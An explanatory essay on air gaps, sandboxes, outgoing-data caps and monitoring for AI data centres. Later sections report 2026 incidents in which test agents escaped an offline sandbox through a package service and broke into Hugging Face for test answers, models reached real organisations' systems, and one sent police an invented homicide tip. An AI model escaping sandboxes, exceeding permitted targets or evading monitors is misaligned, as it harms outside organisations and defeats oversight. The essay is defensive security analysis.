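Most barriers in use can fairly be criticised as too complex. A modern firewall, a proxy or the software behind a virtual machine can run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody has read all of it as patiently as an attacker would. But some barriers are much simpler. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, proposes giving critical components only the features they need and checking them with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. A proof doesn't cover a leak that nobody thought to specify, but it can still make a small gateway far more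 trustworthy than an ordinary firewall, so the criticism doesn't apply to every barrier.

### Twenty settings

How likely is it that something is wrong? Suppose that a barrier depends on 20 settings, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that leaves an opening. If the errors are independent:

chance of at least one opening = 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 per cent

With 69 settings, the chance of at least one opening is about even. The chance also grows with time, because administrators keep making changes. If they make 20 changes a month and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaving an opening, the chance of at least one opening in a year is 91 per cent.

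The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but there is reason to expect openings to outlast other mistakes. Engineers complain within the hour if a wrong setting blocks something they need, whereas a setting that allows something it should block doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

Real errors are not independent either. An administrator may copy all 20 settings from one template, misunderstand the same option each time it comes up, or run a script that applies one mistake everywhere. The next table shows that shared causes change the result in two directions. In the middle row, a faulty template makes all the settings wrong together 0.5% of the time, and each setting also has a 0.5% chance of going wrong by itself.

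| Cause of errors | At least one of 20 settings is wrong | Two particular settings are both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 18% | 0.01% |
| Half from a shared template | 10% | 0.5% |
| All from a shared template | 1% | 1% |

So the 18 per cent is probably too high for a system in which any single error leaves an opening. But many developers rely on layers, such as a firewall around a proxy, and expect an intruder to need an error in both. Shared causes make that double failure 50 to 100 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. Two barriers from different suppliers, under different administrators, therefore protect better than two copies of the same one.

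If an automatic check finds and corrects nine errors in ten, the chance that any given setting is wrong falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance that at least one is wrong falls from 18 per cent to 2. It is safe to assume that some settings will be wrong in a large system that changes every week, but that assumption is doubtful for a small system that somebody checks daily.

### Who finds the error first

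Many attackers, such as criminals who scan the internet for easy openings, move on to another company when the usual methods fail.

A state may keep looking for an error for years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an operation equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. If such an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each week of finding a particular error, the chance of finding it within two years is 65 per cent.

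However, the developer is also searching for the error. If its own checks have a 5 per cent chance each week of finding it, the attacker finds it first only about one time in six. The premise that the attacker "will" find the error therefore holds only if the developer searches slowly or new errors keep appearing and give the attacker more chances, as happens in a cluster that takes in new packages every day.

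The search for weaknesses can also come from inside the system. Code that a model writes during a test already runs behind the outer firewall and can try thousands of things in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, although their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at this threat.

### Errors that survive an air gap

Removing a network cable eliminates the risk of misconfiguring that connection, but an air gap requires removing every path between the computer and open networks, and someone has to make sure no new ones appear.

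The management controller, a small processor on a server's main board, is a path that people overlook. Guo and Tomlinson explain that administrators use it to monitor, restart and reprogram a server remotely, and that it works independently of the operating system over its own network. An engineer could unplug the cluster's main network but leave the management network connected to the office.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists ways an attacker can reach an AI model, including wrong settings, digital access to air-gapped networks, and less secure copies of the data elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops. An air gap around the cluster would not protect those copies.

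Suppose that a technician carries a drive across the air gap on each of 250 working days a year and skips a check once in 1,000 times. The chance of at least one slip in the year is 22 per cent, higher than the 18 per cent for the 20 settings. The slips are less dangerous, because an attacker benefits only if that drive carries something harmful, while anyone in the world can try an open port on an internet-facing server. Even so, the advantage of an air gap shrinks as more things cross it.

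The argument for physical isolation is therefore strongest for a system that seldom needs anything from outside and that a patient, well-funded adversary wants to break into. It is weak for an ordinary office server, and the cluster falls in between.

### The case for logical separation

Cloud companies keep thousands of customers apart on shared equipment mostly with software, an approach they call logical separation. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2020), argued that combining virtualisation, encryption and automatic rules can match physical separation and often exceed it.

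The core argument of AWS's *Drivers for Physical Separation Requirements* is that the most common routes to unauthorised access are remote attacks, human error and insiders. Putting a customer's servers in a separate locked cage does little to prevent any of these, because attackers can still come in over the network, administrators can mistype a rule, and insiders can log in.

Shared systems are also easier to inspect. AWS's *Logical Separation Compared to Physical Separation* lists a common system of logins and permissions, central records of every request and of past and present settings, and encryption for data in storage and in transit. A program could use such records to compare all 20 settings with an approved list every hour. In an isolated room, a person often has to go in and check them. A cloud company can also patch a flaw across its whole fleet without waiting for someone to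 carry the fix in. That delay matters for isolated computers, as it does for offline vehicles.

AWS adds that small, separate installations cost more, take longer to certify, get new security features later and have fewer backup sites. If an installation has only one server room, a fire there could end the service.

People also work around barriers that slow them down. An engineer who has to wait two days for a package may bring it in on a private USB stick, or connect a server to the internet through a phone. Security staff can't monitor these workarounds if they don't know about them. If engineers can get packages in a minute under a moderate restriction, they have no reason to work around it.

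These are good arguments, although AWS is arguing for a product it sells and now marks the paper as for historical reference only. Their main limit is that AWS uses "physical separation" to mean separate hardware that is still on a network. Its claim covers systems that people can reach "over a network or the Internet". An air gap takes a system out of that group and closes the direct route for remote attacks, the first of AWS's three common routes. The paper gives good reasons not to buy separate servers and then connect them exactly as before, but it doesn't show that software can match an air gap.

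Cloud companies have also used hardware isolation when customers required it. AWS combined virtualisation and encryption with servers dedicated to one customer to meet a US Defense Department requirement for physical separation. Google Cloud offers the department an air-gapped appliance that stays in the customer's sole custody.

### Where the US military requires separate hardware

The *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) contains the US Defense Information Systems Agency's rules for cloud companies that hold military data. The agency agrees with these companies that careful configuration can reduce many of the threats in shared systems. But it warns that flaws in virtualisation, interfaces and management systems could give outsiders a hidden way in, or give the cloud company's own staff access, and that the remaining risk "may or may not be acceptable", depending on how sensitive the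 data is.

| Impact level | Example of data | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public websites | No requirements beyond the government's ordinary cloud approval |
| 4 | Sensitive but unclassified | Strong virtual separation, with evidence that it works |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including national security systems | Virtual between federal bodies, physical from everyone else |
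| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Dedicated equipment in an approved building, as a closed environment |

At Level 5, the choice depends mainly on who else shares the hardware. DISA accepts the risk of a breakout between two federal agencies because both are inside the government and answer to the same authorities, but it doesn't accept that risk with outside customers. It is also concerned that police could seize a disk in a case against another customer and take military data that happens to be on it.

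DISA's text on Level 5 is inconsistent. An earlier passage allows logical separation from outside customers at Levels 2, 4 and 5, but the detailed rules for Level 5 require physical separation. DISA notes that the section is under review. The stricter reading is probably right, because Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* states the same requirement. *DISA Releases Rev 5 Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, by the consultancy InfusionPoints, adds that a recent revision removed an arrangement for running isolated Level 5 work inside a Level 4 service.

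Similarly, the AI developer could let its own teams share servers through virtual machines but keep any job that accesses the weights off rented hardware shared with unknown customers.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A gateway can leave a path open but limit its speed so that the most valuable file would take too long to steal. Transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the transfer rate, and one terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

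| Outgoing limit | One terabyte of model weights | A 256-bit encryption key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | About 3 millionths of a second |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | About 0.0003 seconds |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | About 0.03 seconds |

A limit of 1 Mbit/s allows roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, which is enough for logs and test scores. Engineers would notice the limit only when transferring large amounts of data.

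Thiergart and colleagues make such a limit central to their draft. They put every system that handles the weights in a "weight enclave", a small inner network, and cap its outgoing data in hardware. An intruder who took over the gateway could raise a cap set in its software, but a hardware cap holds even if every other defence has failed unnoticed. The draft suggests ways to stay under the cap, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers out, or sending out a broad plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

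The draft gives no figure for the cap because the right one depends on the model's size and the adversary. A developer can calculate the cap from how long it wants a theft to take. For example, a cap of about 250 kbit/s would make stealing one terabyte take a year.

The calculation can overstate the protection a slow link provides. A thief may take a compressed copy of the weights a quarter of the size, which would take 23 days at 1 Mbit/s. Using two gateways with the same cap would halve the time. A 93-day transfer is also safer than a 13-minute one only if somebody notices it before it finishes. A slow link does make traffic easier to monitor. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of traffic in AI data centres. At 1 Mbit/s, a whole day's output is under 11 gigabytes, which a single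 computer can search.

Any limit on outgoing data that is loose enough to be useful also lets small secrets through. A cryptographic key gets out before anyone can react, so it should be kept in a device that never releases it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to pass on some of the methods that improve AI systems. An outgoing limit protects large files from theft, but it doesn't reduce the risk of hijacking because it doesn't stop incoming commands, which are short.

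### What NIST asks of factories and plants

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps in a chemical plant. *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, an article in the trade publication Industrial Cyber, suggests that the guide doesn't treat an air gap as the normal way to protect these computers. The article says that air-gapped networks used to shield such equipment, but that this is no longer realistic because companies now connect their systems to raise productivity.

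In Industrial Cyber's *Adapting NIST SP 800-82r3 to tackle complexity of cyber threats*, Christian Hager of the security supplier Fend highlights the NIST guide's emphasis on dividing networks into small segments and securing each device. He also notes that the guide describes five layers of defence and identifies data diodes as useful. Fend makes data diodes, so he would be likely to mention them.

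NIST's general catalogue of security controls also allows either physical or logical separation. Its entry on boundaries, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, requires organisations to use one or the other to keep the parts that the public can reach on a subnetwork away from their internal systems. All outside connections must pass through managed points such as gateways.

This suggests putting the plant's robot and its base station on a separate network, with one gateway that passes recordings to the office. Removing the gateway as well would go beyond usual practice.

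### RAND's five levels and the work on the highest

For AI models, most discussion starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, and Level 2 professionals who take easy opportunities. Level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 the routine operations of leading state agencies, and Level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations.

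"Securing AI Model Weights", a RAND report, concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. According to SecurityWeek, the report said the necessary measures could take five years to implement. These included completely isolated networks, and chips that decrypt the weights for use but never release the decrypted version.

Thiergart and colleagues' March 2026 draft is the most detailed attempt so far to turn Level 5 into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from leading AI companies and wants those companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The draft prohibits any connection between the AI developer's protected network and an outside one. Nobody may bring a wireless device into the protected rooms, and anyone who enters without an escort must have the highest clearance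 and be with a second person.

The draft uses "air-gapped" more loosely than Shirey does. Its protected network can join buildings in different cities over encrypted links, so the separation between buildings depends on the encryption devices. The draft requires at least two of these devices in a row, from different suppliers, which guards against the kind of shared error in the 20 settings. It leaves open whether even this would withstand an attack by a state. The draft also counts the weight enclaves as air-gapped, though code and requests cross their boundaries. On the ladder, an enclave is a separate network with a controlled gateway.

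The requirement that equipment have its wireless parts "physically removed or disabled" needs tighter wording, because a supplier could read "disabled" as permission to turn them off in a settings menu, as with the laptop's Wi-Fi.

The draft would make it hard for a developer to train a model across several sites. Each enclave has to stay in one building and can't connect directly to another, so large transfers between them have to be carried on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible. They also admit that nobody has a reliable way to detect harmful material hidden in incoming training data.

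RAND is more optimistic about a narrower task. In its August 2026 report, it concludes that organisations could already use proven technology, including strict partitions and one-way links, to build Level 5 data centres that only run finished models. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's conclusion is consistent with the Task Force's later date because a finished model can run for months on the same software, while a team developing a new one changes its code every day.

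No official standard yet settles when to use software restrictions and when to use physical isolation. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data centres lacked established security standards of their own, and their draft describes air-gapping as "sometimes" necessary for operators. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists the Task Force's work, a RAND standard for Level 3 and a framework from NIST's own AI centre. If a supplier claims "Level 5" security, the buyer should ask which document the supplier followed and who checked that it did.

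### Matching the barrier to the system

| Likely adversary | What is at stake | Need for outside data | Suitable barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and opportunists | A machine that is easy to replace | Constant | Firewall with an allowlist and automatic updates |
| Criminals | Customer records | Constant | Well-run logical separation with frequent checks of the settings |
| Criminals or a competitor | Control of the plant's robot and its recordings | A few transfers a day | Separate network with a controlled gateway |
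| Untrusted code, including code from an AI model | Other jobs, and systems outside the company | A known set of packages | Separate hardware with no live route out, and packages copied in beforehand |
| A state's routine operations | Weights of a valuable model still in development | Daily | Separate network, with the weights in an inner one and a hardware cap on outgoing data |
| A state's top priority | Weights of a finished model | Requests and answers only | Dedicated building with one-way links and fixed software |
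| A state's top priority | A master encryption key | Almost none | Full air gap, and a device that never releases the key |

Valuable systems usually attract capable thieves, and both the value and the threat favor physical isolation. The need for outside data often favors software restrictions instead. When these factors conflict, the developer should first try to reduce that need, for example by copying in a month's software packages at once, because a strict barrier that people cross all day can end up weaker than a moderate one.

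The cluster fits more than one row, so the developer should divide it. The developer can keep the weights on an inner network that limits how much data can leave, and test model-written code on servers that hold no weights and have no live connection. Engineers can use a third group of ordinary online machines to find and download packages. Applying the strictest row to the whole cluster would stop most of the engineers' work, while applying the loosest would leave the weights protected only by a firewall.

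## Why AI developers cut their models off from the live internet in 2026

In 2026, AI models in training or testing repeatedly got onto the internet when their developers wanted them offline. The models were working as agents, so they could use tools such as a browser or a command line as well as write text. These cases give engineers some real evidence to consider alongside the general arguments for software restrictions and physical isolation.

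In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of a supposedly offline environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had accessed the computer systems of real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training offline reached the public web and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot.

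The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* also mentions breaches by models from Google DeepMind and Meta, but doesn't describe them.

### Defeated barriers, missing barriers and misused access

The July agents got past an existing barrier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), engineers had tested the sandbox beforehand, but it gave the agents access to an internal service that supplied software packages. That service had its own internet connection for downloading them. The AI cluster's internal store has the same weakness.

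Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's tests ran in an outside partner's environment with internet access left open by mistake, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. Anthropic said in its July disclosure that neither company knew about the error until extra monitoring revealed it.

The instructions for these tests falsely stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic's preliminary view is that Claude may have mistaken signs of a real connection for part of a simulation. The company now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if a configuration error leaves the model connected, although a model can disobey it.

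In other cases the developer or tester had granted internet access and the model misused it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, connected agents to the live internet in a test that began on 25 July, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer.

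Anthropic later found milder examples among its own tests. In one, according to Search Engine Journal, a small Claude model doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam.

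Software restrictions and physical isolation are both ways to keep a machine offline, so only cases in which the operator wanted it offline can show which works better. AISI wanted its agents online, so an air gap would have prevented the misuse only by making the test impossible. Cases like AISI's can help a developer decide whether to grant access and how to supervise it, but not which barrier to choose.

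| Case | What the operator wanted | What went wrong | Would removing the path have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | No internet access | The agents defeated the barrier | Yes for Hugging Face, but not for OpenAI's own systems on the same side of the gap |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | No internet access | Nobody had closed the connection | Yes, if somebody had checked that it was gone |
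| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | No internet access | A wrong setting left a gap, and the model used it | Yes |
| AISI's test, July | Access for downloading tools | The models went beyond their permitted targets | Only by ruling out the test |

The September case was partly a defeated barrier and partly a missing one. OpenAI had built a barrier, but part of it was misconfigured, and the model had to find that part.

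A wrong setting therefore played a role in two of the three cases in which the operator wanted the model offline. Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests similarly found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, none of which led to harm outside the sandbox, but no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software. Companies decide what to search for and what to publish, so these cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. They do suggest that a developer should check its settings before worrying about unknown flaws, since the check takes little effort. Anthropic now wants this check done before every test of a model's hacking skills.

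An air gap would not remove the need for that check, because a partner that forgets to close a connection could also forget to unplug a cable. But a new server in a rack has no internet access until somebody connects it, while a new virtual machine in a cloud service may have access until somebody removes it.

### Fifteen minutes to notice, two hours to stop

OpenAI's monitoring system detected a breach during a training run on 20 September, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. More than two hours then passed before somebody stopped the run by hand.

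A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within that time that the alert is false. If the September alert was in this class, they took at least four times as long.

The model did little with its time online, and one of its queries asked for the capital of France. But the delay would matter a great deal if an intruder or a model were copying out something valuable. On a 10 Gbit/s link, a terabyte of model weights could be copied out before the alert. A hardware cap of 1 Mbit/s would let only about 1 gigabyte out in two and a quarter hours. A developer who relies on people to stop a run should therefore set the cap based on how long they actually take to stop it, including on a Sunday, when this breach happened.

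Fifteen minutes was still a great improvement on earlier cases:

| Case | Time before the company understood what had happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents before and during the Hugging Face attack | About eight weeks from the first signs in late May |
| Claude in a test in January | About seven months |
| The false tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days |

An OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related fault in early July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests involved. Anthropic missed the January case in the first search of its records because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done.

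OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one, since OpenAI had used the same incident to improve its monitoring. Anthropic's new blocking tools likewise stopped every case it had reported, but its engineers already knew about those cases. A new kind of misbehaviour might take longer to catch.

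### No single compromise

OpenAI's main design rule, which dates from 18 August, is that taking over one job or supporting service should not give an intruder or model access to the internet or other internal networks. The package service did not meet this standard in July, because whoever controlled it also controlled its connection.

The AI cluster's operators could meet the rule by putting a separate firewall, run by different administrators, outside the package store. The firewall would let the store contact only a few package sites. Someone who took over the store would then have to find a second error to reach anything else, which is harder if the store and the firewall don't share a template.

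The September breach came a month after OpenAI published the rule, and a single wrong setting seems to have been enough to cause it. OpenAI had only started to apply its new requirements in August, so the rule may not yet have covered everything in that training run. The rule also addresses only compromised parts, but a misconfigured part can let traffic through without anyone compromising it. A stricter rule would require that no single compromise or mistake be able to give a model access to the internet.

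OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the breach, proposed that before continuing a major training run of this kind, developers should also have to write a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe. The company said it was still working towards full versions of such arguments.

### The two cut-offs

Anthropic announced on 9 October that it was removing live internet access from all its internal evaluations, the tests it uses to measure what its models can do and how they behave. Previously, it had cut off only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. The restriction will last until Anthropic is satisfied that its security and monitoring reliably catch the kind of behaviour it had found. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also stopped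 using some public tests and moved others offline.

OpenAI's cut-off covers training as well. The company had replaced the live web with a stored copy before 20 September. After the breach, it paused training of its most advanced models, strengthened the barriers, and resumed training on 1 October. It described the new arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", and has not said what improvements would justify restoring it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, kept the rule in place.

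Neither cut-off stops customers' models from browsing the web. OpenAI relies more on barriers and monitoring while a model is in training, because the model may not yet behave as intended. Once the model has passed its safety reviews, the company relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the product. The offline period therefore protects outsiders from unfinished models, but the finished models eventually go online.

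One of OpenAI's tests helps to explain this approach. The company measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems while working on the same hacking tasks as in July. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the standing instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product. Those measures make the model less likely to look for a path, but they don't block any. A developer can use them behind any barrier.

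### How a stored copy stands in for the web

AI developers train agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results. An agent learning to research a question needs something to search, and one learning to use a booking site needs a site to click on. OpenAI provides both through what it calls an offline world.

The company first downloads and saves a large number of web pages while connected to the internet, then builds an index that lists which pages contain which words. The agent's searches go to this index instead of a public search engine. When the agent follows a link, it receives the saved page. The website's real server gets no request, so it has no record of the visit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses simulated online environments.

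Saved pages work well for reading and have two advantages over the live web. Every model sees the same pages, so a developer can fairly compare models tested months apart. The developer can also leave out pages that contain the test's answers. The July agents broke into outside systems largely to find answers to their test.

A saved web page holds only one reply from a server, while a live site works out a new reply for each visitor, for example when somebody enters travel dates or submits a form. To reproduce this offline, engineers have to build a working imitation of the site, which will do only what they thought of. An offline agent also has no contact with other people, so it can't learn how a stranger will answer its email.

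Saved pages also go out of date, and some pages are missing from the collection. OpenAI acknowledges both limits in its advice on a ChatGPT feature that searches stored pages. It recommends the feature for research on stable subjects, but not for work that needs up-to-the-minute information or a particular page. The training environment is a separate system with the same limits.

Small gaps in the collection add up. Suppose that a task requires ten particular pages and the copy contains each of them with a probability of 95 per cent. If the gaps are independent:

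chance that all ten pages are there = 0.95¹⁰ = 60 per cent

Four tasks in ten would then be impossible as set, or one in ten with 99 per cent coverage. Many real tasks have several possible sources, so the true share is probably lower.

Impossible tasks are a security problem as well as a waste of computing time. The July test contained 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Anthropic warns that agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area. A developer that moves its tasks to a stored copy should therefore confirm that each one can still be solved there, or the move may give the models more reason to test the barrier.

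Developers who have agents practise on copies of websites also have to block access to the live internet. In one of Anthropic's cases, an unreleased model was meant to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form. Without a live connection, it would have received an error message.

### Still a software restriction

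Headlines about training "without the internet" describe what the model can reach, not whether the computers are air-gapped.

OpenAI's November post lists sandboxes, virtual machines, and "network and cloud perimeters" that cut the cluster off from the internet. Sandboxes and virtual machines are software. A cloud perimeter is a set of rules in the cloud company's equipment, and that equipment could carry the traffic if somebody changed the rules. OpenAI may have physically separated some of its network without mentioning it, but none of the measures it describes requires that.

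Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some outside connections for performance measurements, logging and authentication, and that its own testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has since installed fixes and tightened the network rules. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the company does not consider complete isolation feasible for now, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

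That describes OpenAI's present systems more than what is possible. Measurements and logs only have to travel outwards, so a data diode could carry them. Authentication needs a reply, but a developer can run the server that checks passwords inside the isolated network. Both changes would take work, and a diode would still let a model send information out.

Anthropic's measures are software restrictions too. A firewall rule on its computing clusters blocks all outgoing traffic by default. Its recommended sandbox for outside testers has no internet access and connects only to the model. On the ladder of barriers, the arrangements the two companies describe rank no higher than a separate network with a controlled gateway.

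### Whether a better sandbox would have been enough

Some security specialists think only an air gap is enough. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Sidhu argues that agents will look for a weakness in each layer and use it to reach the next. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation. Both men work for companies that sell security services, and they spoke in July, four weeks before OpenAI published its full account.

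That account supports them on one point, which is that a developer can't be sure its next sandbox has no unknown flaws, however carefully its engineers build it. The sandbox had passed OpenAI's tests, yet the agents found flaws in it that nobody had known about.

But the account also shows that the July sandbox had an avoidable weakness, a live link to a shared service that was online. If engineers had copied the packages in beforehand, the agents would not have had that route. Anthropic found no breakouts from its own sandbox software, which also suggests that a well-built sandbox can contain agents. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic relied on automated monitors to search its records, and an earlier search had missed a real incident.

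OpenAI takes a position between the two. It concluded from what happened in July that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone", and it added monitoring and further barriers rather than an air gap. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose job the company has confirmed, complained that people kept telling him to just disconnect the models. According to InfoCom, he explained that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that disconnecting models would add enough security to justify the burden on a company that did it alone.

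The engineer explains well why disconnection is hard, but the same point also strengthens the case for it. Thousands of people who keep changing the settings will make mistakes, and a physical gap around the whole cluster would stop those mistakes from connecting it to the internet.

An air gap would not stop the agents from attacking whatever else is inside it. In July they also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An air gap around OpenAI's entire research network would have protected Hugging Face but left that cluster exposed. The developer would still need sandboxes inside the gap to keep the agents away from its other systems and from one another.

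Tests by outside partners are harder to isolate. The partner's sandbox needs a connection to the model, which normally runs in the developer's data centre. To air-gap such a test, the developer would have to either give the partner a copy of the weights, which creates a new risk of theft, or bring the testers into its own building.

The developer's own tests of its models' hacking skills are the strongest candidates for an air gap. They require a model that is good at finding flaws, often with its usual safeguards switched off, and most need only a fixed set of programs and targets. For the AI cluster, an air gap could mean one locked room with its own servers and a copy of the model, with no cable to the rest of the building.

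## Moving data across an air gap

Computers in a locked test room with no cable to the rest of the building still need software, and the engineers outside still need the test results. Somebody has to carry each across the gap or send it through a one-way link. Most known attacks on air-gapped systems have exploited such transfers.

### Bringing software in

Suppose an engineer wants a new software package on the servers in the test room. A careful transfer has seven steps:

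1. The engineer requests the package by name and version, lists every other package it depends on, and gets a colleague's approval.
2. A technician downloads the files on a separate online computer that nobody uses for email or browsing.
3. The technician scans the files with malware scanners from two different suppliers.
4. The technician checks each file's digital signature, a code that only the holder of the publisher's secret key can produce.
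5. The technician copies the files to a numbered disc or drive that the organisation bought for this purpose.
6. Inside the room, the technician repeats the scan and the signature check on a computer with no connection to the test servers.
7. The technician records what came in, when, on which disc and with whose approval.

The scan is the weakest check because scanners mostly recognise malicious software that somebody has already found elsewhere. They stop common infections but can easily miss a program that a state wrote for one target.

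A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it. To check it, the technician needs the publisher's public key. The key should not come from the same page as the download, because an intruder who replaced the file could have replaced the key too. A signature doesn't show that the publisher's own computers were clean. In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in updates from the American software company SolarWinds, which unknowingly signed and distributed them, so the updates would have passed the signature check.

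Many packages in public collections have no signature from their author. The technician can instead calculate a file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with a fingerprint from an independent source.

A write-once optical disc is safer than a USB stick for carrying data into the room. A USB stick contains a small processor, so one that has been tampered with can do more than store files, and any computer it is plugged into can write to it. Nothing in the room can add data to the disc once the technician has finalized it. Either one should stay in the room so that it can't carry hidden data out.

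The second check catches files that changed on the download computer after the first check, or a disc that somebody swapped on the way. If the publisher announces months later that one version was malicious, engineers can use the record to look up which servers received it.

### Taking results out

The main worry when moving data out is exposure. An engineer who wants to export a set of test scores names the file and the person who will receive it. A program inside the room converts the scores to plain text, because spreadsheets and word-processor documents can contain hidden material. Someone who did not produce the file then reads and approves it. The technician writes it to a new disc, opens it outside on a separate computer, scans it, and files a copy with the record. The scan is worthwhile because the room's servers run code from a model that practises hacking, and some of that code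 could end up in the results.

Reviewers can read every outgoing file only if little data leaves the room. A thousand scores fill about 20 pages, but a gigabyte of plain-text logs contains roughly 170 million words, which would take one person more than 11,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Engineers should therefore summarise the logs inside the room and export only the summary. They should also round the scores, because the last digits of a number with eight decimal places could hide a message that a reviewer wouldn't notice.

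Someone can get around a cap on outgoing network traffic by carrying data out on a large drive. A pocket-sized drive could hold a terabyte of model weights, while the same data would fill about 1,400 CDs. If only CDs can leave the room, the approver can also easily see when someone is taking out more than usual.

### How a data diode works

A data diode is a one-way link that can replace carrying data on a disc. The usual kind is an optical fibre with only a light source on the sending side and only a light detector on the receiving side, while an ordinary fibre connection has both at each end. Even an intruder who controls the computers on both sides can't send anything back over the link, because nothing on the receiving side can shine light into the fibre.

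Most network software can't use such a link directly. When one computer sends another a file, the two normally exchange messages to open a connection, and the receiver then confirms each batch of data. If no confirmation arrives, the sender tries again and eventually stops.

Diode makers therefore add a stand-in computer on each side. The sending-side computer accepts the file over an ordinary two-way connection and confirms that it has arrived. It then transmits the file over the diode in numbered pieces, without waiting for a reply. The receiving-side computer puts the pieces in order and delivers the file as though it were the original sender.

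A one-way link returns no confirmation that a file arrived, so the sender has to transmit extra copies. Suppose a one-gigabyte file travels as a million pieces and the link loses one piece in 10,000. A single transmission would lose about 100 pieces. If the sender transmits everything twice and the losses are independent, each piece has a one in 100 million chance of being lost both times, so the whole file arrives about 99 per cent of the time. A third copy reduces the chance that any piece is missing to about one in a million. Real losses often come in bursts, for example when the receiving computer falls behind, so the sender should leave some time between copies.

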